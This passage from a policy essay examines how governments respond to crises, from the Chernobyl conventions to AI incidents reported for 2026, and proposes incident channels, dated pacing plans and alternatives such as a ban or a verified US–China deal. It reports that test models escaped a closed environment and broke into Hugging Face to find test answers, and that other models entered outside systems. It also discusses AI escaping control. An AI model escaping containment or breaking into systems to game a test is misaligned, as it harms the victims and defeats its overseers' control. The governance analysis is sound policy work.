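- A country in trouble may ask for help, and the others must promptly say whether they can give it, but they may refuse.

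Governments achieved this speed partly by leaving out the hardest subjects. The conventions contain no rules on how to build or run a reactor, no penalties and no compensation for neighbouring countries. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report these voluntarily. The duty applies only if the release could matter for another country's safety, and the government responsible makes that judgement. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident at its nuclear plant there. A treaty on the safety of power plants took until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

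An AI agreement made this quickly would probably also require countries to warn others rather than limit training. It would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one, because other countries could measure fallout but might not recognise an attack by an AI system or know who had built the system.

### The incidents of 2026

The company Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI system had broken into its servers. It reported the attack to the police without knowing whose system was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the attacker was a group of its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment with some safeguards turned off, but they got out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s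 servers*).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. A testing partner's mistake had given the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

These incidents did little lasting damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the OpenAI incident injured nobody and cost little. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

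Company staff and executives responded by calling for a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers on slowing automated AI research, came out about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It does not mention the incidents, and its signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because they considered a planned approach better than a panicked one.

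In a September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among democracies and finally with China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee in charge, and should make sure its models do not break into other systems. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,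 sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had questioned that approach two weeks earlier, pointing out that Amodei's own company was winning the commercial race.

The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Chris Painter presented evidence from METR, which he leads (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

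The European Commission had the strongest legal powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research. The EU had finished that law in 2024, and the only binding rules officials could apply were those prepared before the incidents.

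The United States and China announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September, about nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents may have encouraged them to include the channel, but plans for a dialogue dated back to May. Governments have adopted no new binding international rules in response to the incidents.

### Why no binding rule followed

The table compares the five crises. The first three columns of results follow Wilkinson and colleagues, and the last two are the author's judgement.

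| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 | Chernobyl | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the major powers | Widespread | Widespread but limited | Very large, but governments blamed one another | Mainly the Soviet Union and Europe | Small, mainly American |
| Agreement on the cause | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong after August 1986 | Partial |
| Trusted experts | Yes | Yes | Often politicised | Yes | Some |
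| Institutions ready | Yes | National only | Weak | Yes, with guidelines | Mainly in the EU |
| International result | Stronger banking rules | Clearer norms | A weak agreement | Two conventions | A channel without a public definition of an incident |

The shock was small and one-sided. American companies had built the models, and China had had no comparable public accident, so Beijing could treat a slowdown as an American project. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

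Experts also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Ajeya Cotra, one of three researchers who investigated the OpenAI case for METR and the safety group Redwood Research, told Patel (2026, *Ajeya Cotra*) that it might be the clearest warning shot "we ever get". But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue", because OpenAI had given them a hacking task and a faulty incentive, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said in WTOP's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that a story about dangerous models suited a company that needed to raise money.

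There was also little preparation. In *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, Henrys reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said laboratories and government testers lacked adequate means to contain and monitor such systems and warn the people affected. A two-page draft prepared in advance might also have given the US–China channel a definition of "incident", which it lacks.

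The events of 2026 do not refute the Chatham House theory, since most of its conditions were missing and the result was weak. But the theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the shock was too small. Three Mile Island may be a more useful precedent. The accident led to guidelines rather than a treaty, and diplomats turned those guidelines into treaty drafts after Chernobyl. Governments could likewise write a notification text while the details of the 2026 incidents are fresh.

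The size of the shock probably explains why governments did not limit training, and the lack of preparation explains why the channel they announced is so vague. It is still early by the standard of 1986, since the time from the Chernobyl explosion to the adoption of the conventions, counted from OpenAI's disclosure, runs until 21 December 2026. But unlike in 1986, no experts are meeting to draft a convention on AI.

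### The first 90 days

A plan for the next incident should give each step a deadline. The one below is the author's suggestion.

| Days | What to do | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The developer stops the system and warns its government and any victims. That government warns others. | A duty to report, a short form and contacts who answer at any hour |
| 4–14 | Experts from at least two countries establish the basic facts and publish them. Companies preserve their records. | Named investigators and rules on access to confidential data |
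| 15–30 | Leaders choose one or two draft modules and suspend similar tests until developers have fixed the fault. | Draft modules, red lines and legal power to suspend tests |
| 31–60 | Officials adapt the text, consult legislators and ask other countries for comments. | A host, a chair and negotiating instructions |
| 61–90 | Ministers sign, apply the text provisionally and set a review date. | A legal form that needs few ratifications to take effect |

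In 2026, the METR and Redwood researchers published their findings 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. They were a private group from one country, and governments in Beijing or Brussels had no part in choosing them.

The known meetings offer several chances to prepare or adopt a text:

- **14–15 December 2026:** The G20 meets in Miami, where Trump and Xi could settle how their incident channel will work.
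- **3–4 May 2027:** The second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance takes place in New York.
- **September 2027:** UN members review the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital technology.
- **Later dates:** Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the autonomous weapons talks have until 2028 to produce an instrument.

The second Global Dialogue has a more definite task than the first. Its chairs, South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments to reach "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the September review, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The chairs of the first session reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. A shared form for reporting incidents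 is therefore a realistic aim for May, but a binding duty to report is not.

If a developer disclosed a serious incident on 1 February 2027, day 90 would be 2 May, the day before the Global Dialogue opens. The United States and China could negotiate a text in February and March, show it to other governments in April and invite them to join it in New York. For an incident on 1 June, day 90 would be 30 August, shortly before the September review. After an incident in October, no UN meeting on this list would be available, so governments should call a special session, as the nuclear agency did in 1986.

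### Rules made in a hurry

Critics of crisis diplomacy can point to many bad results. Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because its negotiators sidelined their experts when voters wanted to punish Germany. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy. A more recent example is Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It obliged every state to act against terrorism but did not define the term, and some governments used it to justify measures against their political opponents.

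Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, supports international pacing but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. This is a good reason to draft rules early, so that officials can test definitions in exercises and consult countries that crisis talks might exclude. It is also a reason to keep emergency rules narrow and let them lapse after, say, 18 months unless governments renew them.

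The more serious objection is that waiting for harm could be fatal. Leaders can reform banks after a crash, but they may not regain control of an AI system that has copied itself widely. A disaster could also make cooperation harder if each power blamed the other. Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this criticism and call their approach second best.

Governments can also use near misses to restart talks, without waiting for a disaster. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, yet within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the hotline and signed the 1963 test ban. They had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so they knew which terms each side could accept. For example, governments could promise to hold talks within 14 days whenever an AI system enters an outside network without permission, even if it does no damage. Under that rule, OpenAI's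 disclosure would have led to talks by 4 August 2026.

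## Judging whether step-by-step cooperation is working fast enough

Step-by-step cooperation can fail without anyone noticing, because officials may keep meeting and issuing statements even if nothing changes. Legislators, ministers and outside observers can guard against this by deciding in advance what would count as progress, and by when. They also have to compare the pace of diplomacy with the pace of AI development. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous also disagree about whether small steps are worth taking.

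### Signs of activity and signs of effect

Meetings, declarations and signatures show activity, but a government can produce all of them without changing anything else it does. Evidence that cooperation is having an effect is harder to produce. Examples include a notice sent through a channel, data that the other side could not have found for itself, a change in a company's conduct, or a burden that a state accepts.

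Unofficial talks can still contribute to official agreement later. Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of them on AI and security since October 2019. Experts in unofficial talks had agreed that people should control nuclear weapons before the US and Chinese presidents said so in 2024. But signed agreements can also fail. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the United States and China agreed not to support online theft of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

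The US–China incident channel shows how hard it can be to measure effects. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Once it opens, a better measure than the number of notices would be the share of publicly known incidents that the responsible government reported through the channel before the press reported them. Counting notices would mislead, because a year without any could mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

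That measure depends on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent getting into websites without permission would be a likely trigger for the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, so the same year could look like a success or a failure depending on the definition.

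The governments also need information to send. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The companies' September accord with the White House does not require it either. China has broad powers over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. A reporting duty in force in both countries would be better evidence of progress than another meeting.

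Budgets show whether a state is accepting a cost. Lee and Hedlin report that the main US federal centre for testing AI has about $15 million a year and its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although British developers released only one notable model in 2025.

Observers can also measure company conduct against a baseline. The research group Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to Jewish World Review. If eight did so next year, that would be an improvement, but the talks might not be the reason, since companies also change their practices to win customers or obey domestic law.

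Experts who spoke to VOA set a lower standard for the start and would count an exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices as a success. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, a plan that depends on steadily larger concessions will stop early.

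### How a restart goes wrong

Governments can use a weak agreement as a reason not to make a stronger one. Kimmel notes that both Washington and Beijing may want talks that achieve nothing. Such talks give governments something to announce at a summit, make them look responsible and can delay binding rules. Ministers citing the existing agreement to oppose a bill or refuse an inspection is a sign of this failure.

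States may also take a proposal to whichever forum imposes the weakest duties, as Russia did by insisting on the consensus talks in Geneva. Observers can detect this by tracking one specific duty across forums. If "must report within 72 hours" becomes "should share information where appropriate", the duty has disappeared. Shared terms can also hide different meanings. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, the phrase may refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

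A first step that leads to no second is easier to recognise, because the next meeting has no date and nobody is responsible for arranging it. The May 2024 talks on AI ended this way. Nuclear arms control talks began in November 2023 with the first formal round in almost five years, and China suspended them eight months later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks (DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024)).

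Even an established hotline can fail in the kind of crisis it exists for. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call. The defence line also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be far too slow for an AI incident.

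Slower replies to routine messages would be the early sign that cooperation is weakening. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel working, and these would also create a record of reply times. If Beijing usually answers within an hour but stops after a new American chip rule, Washington learns about the problem before it has an emergency to report. A test may come in January, when the tariff truce ends and a new Congress meets. An analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says that Democrats have won both chambers, which leaves Trump less room to keep his promises.

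### A 24-month plan with dated tests

A deadline has little force unless the parties also decide what happens if they miss it. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

The plan below runs from January 2027 to December 2028, just before a new American president takes office. Each step has a fallback and a test that an outsider could apply.

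*Author's illustration. The dates and pass marks are examples.*

| Deadline | Step | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | The incident channel opens | Both governments have published the same definition of an incident and answered nine of ten test messages within an hour | A neutral country, such as Singapore, relays messages |
| 30 September 2027 | Both countries require developers to report serious incidents | Both duties are in force, and officials have jointly reviewed one past incident | The US government passes on reports that companies make under state laws |
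| 31 March 2028 | Experts estimate the compute used in a small training run in each country | Both teams come within 10% of the true figure | They repeat the exercise in a third country |
| 31 December 2028 | Governments give notice of large training runs | Each has announced one run, and the other has checked the compute used | Each publishes its own rules and leaves a draft agreement for its successors |

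The joint review in the second step is one of the functions that Godek and Elmgren propose for a standing US–China dialogue. The rule for changing course has three parts:

- After a missed test, the governments have 60 days to pass it. If they fail again, they switch to the fallback.
- If two steps in a row fail, both governments stop treating the plan as their main route. They concentrate on domestic rules and on agreements with willing partners.
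- If AI advances faster than expected, they halve the time left before each remaining deadline. A sharp acceleration like the one in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 could trigger this.

Suppose the channel passes its test in March. By September, China has a reporting duty in force, but the American bill is stuck in Congress and is still there when the 60 days end on 29 November. Washington then starts passing on reports made under state laws, and the compute exercise goes ahead because it does not depend on the bill. If that exercise fails in March 2028 and again by 30 May, the governments change route with seven months left.

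Someone other than the negotiators should judge the results, because negotiators have an interest in declaring success. A small panel with members from both countries and a chair from a third could publish a pass or fail for each test. The panel should also repeat the first test every month, since a channel that worked in March may no longer work by June.

### The arithmetic of dependence

A plan is fragile when each step depends on the one before. Suppose each of four steps has a 70% chance of success once the previous step has succeeded. The chance of completing all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. For an even chance of completing the plan, each step would need about an 84% chance of success.

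If a plan stops partway, the result depends on whether the completed steps are useful by themselves. The table shows the average result of three designs, with the whole plan valued at four points.

*Author's illustration. The 70% figure is an assumption, not an estimate for any real negotiation.*

| Design of the plan | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is useful until all four steps are complete | 4 × 0.24 | 0.96 |
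| Each step is worth one point but needs the one before | 0.70 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 | 1.77 |
| Each step is worth one point and can go ahead alone | 4 × 0.70 | 2.80 |

The chance of completing everything is 24% in the first two designs, and in the third as well if the steps succeed or fail independently. They probably would not, because a crisis over Taiwan could stop every step that needs China's cooperation. A domestic reporting law would survive such a crisis, so a good plan includes some steps that one government can finish alone.

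This way of counting assumes that the early steps provide some protection. If only a limit on the most powerful AI would prevent a catastrophe, the points for the early steps matter much less than the 24% chance of reaching the final step. Some critics therefore reject the step-by-step approach.

### Going straight to a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that evaluations before release and export controls are far from enough. Miotti thinks the greatest danger is that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and AI's abilities are growing much faster than research into controlling it. Better testing and reporting would leave companies free to keep trying to build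 superintelligence.

Miotti's best argument against waiting is that governments that spend years on small steps could lose their chance to enforce a ban. Governments could monitor a ban today because few companies can make advanced chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But within a few years, better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed to build banned systems so much that monitoring becomes impossible.

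Under the proposal, the United States would first ban superintelligence at home and then form an agreement with other countries, whose members could use sanctions, export controls and intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. Some object that rivals will not agree, and Miotti replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, while this ban would require the leading countries to give up a technology their own companies are trying to build. MIRI, whose draft agreement would also halt development, answers in *The Coalition* (2025) that enemies have often allied against a greater threat, as Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1941. That precedent applies only if both governments already see superintelligence as the greater threat.

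ControlAI's progress so far consists mostly of activity, such as briefing lawmakers and gathering signatures. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, along with more than 90 US congressional offices. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), describes the British campaign as among the fastest in recent political history. With about three full-time advisers, the campaign obtained 125 signatures from politicians, two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in 16 months. A ban would need this kind of political support, which does not by itself restrict any developer.

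### One verified deal between Washington and Beijing

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), proposes a long slowdown instead of a permanent ban. In its scenario, which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on making AI safe.

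The deal also has an unusual safeguard against collapse. Each country could disable or destroy the computing power that the other had added since the deal began (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). For example, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without starting a world war.

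The best reason for a single deal is that small measures don't stop the race, while a verified agreement could let both countries slow down together. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, puts the median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, which is also the last deadline in the 24-month plan above. His forecast implies an even chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the time Washington and Beijing had begun to notify each other of training runs.

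Supporters of Plan A argue against a halt without an end date because agreements decay. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the Iran nuclear deal, and concludes that governments should get what they need from a pause within a decade or two. But a ten-year deal could also decay, and AI Futures Project's *Plan A* calls for better research on how often deals do.

Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, warns that the plan could make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Countries would accumulate computing power during the pause, and developers could then quickly redirect it to a race. The paper replies that researchers would also have learned more about controlling AI by then, which might reduce the risk by more than the faster race would increase it. The AI Futures Project suggests a version of the plan that limits computing power directly. It estimates that a tenfold cut in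 research compute would make rapid AI self-improvement about six times slower.

The political objection is more serious. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that verifying a deal does not settle who gains from it. China would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse to give. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Kimmel adds that China is racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and may do the same in AI.

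Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for an official AI dialogue. The seven former US officials among them thought only two topics, nuclear risk and fixing weaknesses in open-source software, had a better than even chance of meaningful progress. The six experts from unofficial talks and AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is small and comes mainly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the split suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect much less progress than people who study AI risk.

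The plan's supporters put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. The 24% in the earlier example is not evidence that small steps would do better, because the figure is invented and the steps in that example lead only to notices of training runs. Kokotajlo also supports some small steps, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a rule that companies use, say, 80% of their compute to serve customers. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which is much closer to a step-by-step approach than the original plan was.

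### Accepting that rules will stay fragmented

Others think governments should stop waiting for a global system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* observes that the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing incompatible rules. It argues that governance will increasingly emerge where people use AI, such as in hospitals, pharmaceutical laboratories and banks' credit decisions. The strongest reason for this approach is that it does not need Washington and Beijing to agree, so a hospital regulator can act this year and its rules will still work if a summit fails.

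This side can reply to supporters of a ban or a single deal that people may suffer years of ordinary harm while diplomats pursue an agreement that never comes. Miotti answers that rules on use cannot control a system that escapes its users. The Council on Foreign Relations essay does not really dispute this, because it deals with AI adoption and sets chips and data centres aside. It therefore makes a good case for different national rules on medical AI, but a weak one for leaving frontier training to each country.

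Accepting fragmentation makes most sense if AI changes society gradually. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that if the race has no visible endpoint, the best strategy is to maintain an advantage while working on shared problems. China's government appears to think similarly. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. That could make a ban on superintelligence easier for Beijing to accept, since it would give up something it is not pursuing, but it could also make Beijing less willing to admit inspectors to its data centres to guard against a danger it considers remote.

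AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. Governments could run the 24-month plan once in two years, or five times in ten years with a harder final step each time. They can't yet tell how long they have, so they should draft and test the limits they might need while the smaller steps are under way, instead of waiting for the last deadline to pass.
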